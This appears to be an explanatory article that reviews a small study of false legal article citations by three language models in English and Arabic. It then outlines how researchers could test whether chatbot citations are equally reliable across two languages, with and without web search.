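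Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) answered from memory in July 2026. The instructions allowed them to answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure. Software compared each answer with a list that Alrajeh had compiled from the official texts.

On the traps, the models cited a false article in 30.0% of English answers and 31.0% of Arabic ones. Accuracy on all the questions differed more between the languages, but neither language consistently scored higher. Nemotron scored 63% in English and 58% in Arabic, Gemini scored 76% and 65%, and GPT-OSS scored 55% and 64%.

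The law being asked about made a far larger difference. When asked which article covered a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. Of the 90 false citations in the study, 82 concerned the Saudi law. The problem persisted in both English and Arabic, the language of the law's official text. The models' reported confidence was not a useful warning either, since it was at least 80% for 91% of their false citations.

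Alrajeh concludes that false citations depend on the law and not on the language of the question. The effect of the law is well supported, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of language. Because of daily limits on free access, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, including 55 from Gemini. The percentages for the traps correspond to 18 false citations in 60 English answers and 18 in 58 Arabic ones. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points fewer in Arabic to 18 more, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. The published language comparison also combines the two laws, and GDPR scores were nearly perfect, so language could make little difference in half of the test.

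The laws cited in this test always exist, and a wrong article number usually leads to a real article on another subject. The test is therefore closer to checking whether citations support the answers than to looking for invented books and papers. It covers only two languages and does not cover web search.

### How to test citations across languages

Researchers have tested the reliability of citations across languages less than they have tested detail or figures. Audits have counted links in many languages, but studies that check whether the cited sources exist mostly use English prompts. Hardly any studies check whether a chatbot's sources support its answers equally well in two languages.

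A better test could start with a few hundred parallel questions in two languages, such as English and Turkish. Half would come from English material and half from Turkish material, and each would name the country it concerns. Researchers would ask them all from the same location in the same week, with the same request for sources. They would repeat each question several times and add a second wording in both languages as a baseline. They would record whether the chatbot searched, and save a copy of every cited page before it could change.

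The test should run once without web search and once with it. Without search, the main task is to check whether each cited work exists. This requires Turkish library catalogs as well as international databases, software that searches for both original and translated titles, and a person to check every reference the software can't find.

With search, the same bilingual graders would match each claim in both languages to its source and decide whether the page supports it fully, partly or not at all. They also need to count claims without any source. An invented pair of answers shows why:

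| | English answer | Turkish answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 10 |
| Claims with a source | 16 | 4 |
| Claims that their source supports | 12 | 4 |
| Share of sourced claims that are supported | 75% | 100% |
| Share of all claims that are supported | 60% | 40% |

The citations in the Turkish answer have no errors, but most of its claims have no citation. A study that graded only the links would rank the Turkish answer first, even though readers can verify more of the English one.

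The number of questions matters more than the number of links, because links in the same answer tend to be similarly reliable. If sources supported 80% of sourced claims in English and 70% in Turkish, a study grading one claim per question would need about 300 questions in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking the same questions in both languages could reduce that number.

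If the Turkish citations turned out worse, the researchers could then swap the pages, giving the model the pages from the English search with the Turkish question and the pages from the Turkish search with the English one. If the citations were poor with the Turkish pages even when the question was in English, the search results would be the likely cause. If they were poor with the Turkish question even when the pages came from the English search, the problem would be in how the model reads or cites pages when it answers in Turkish.
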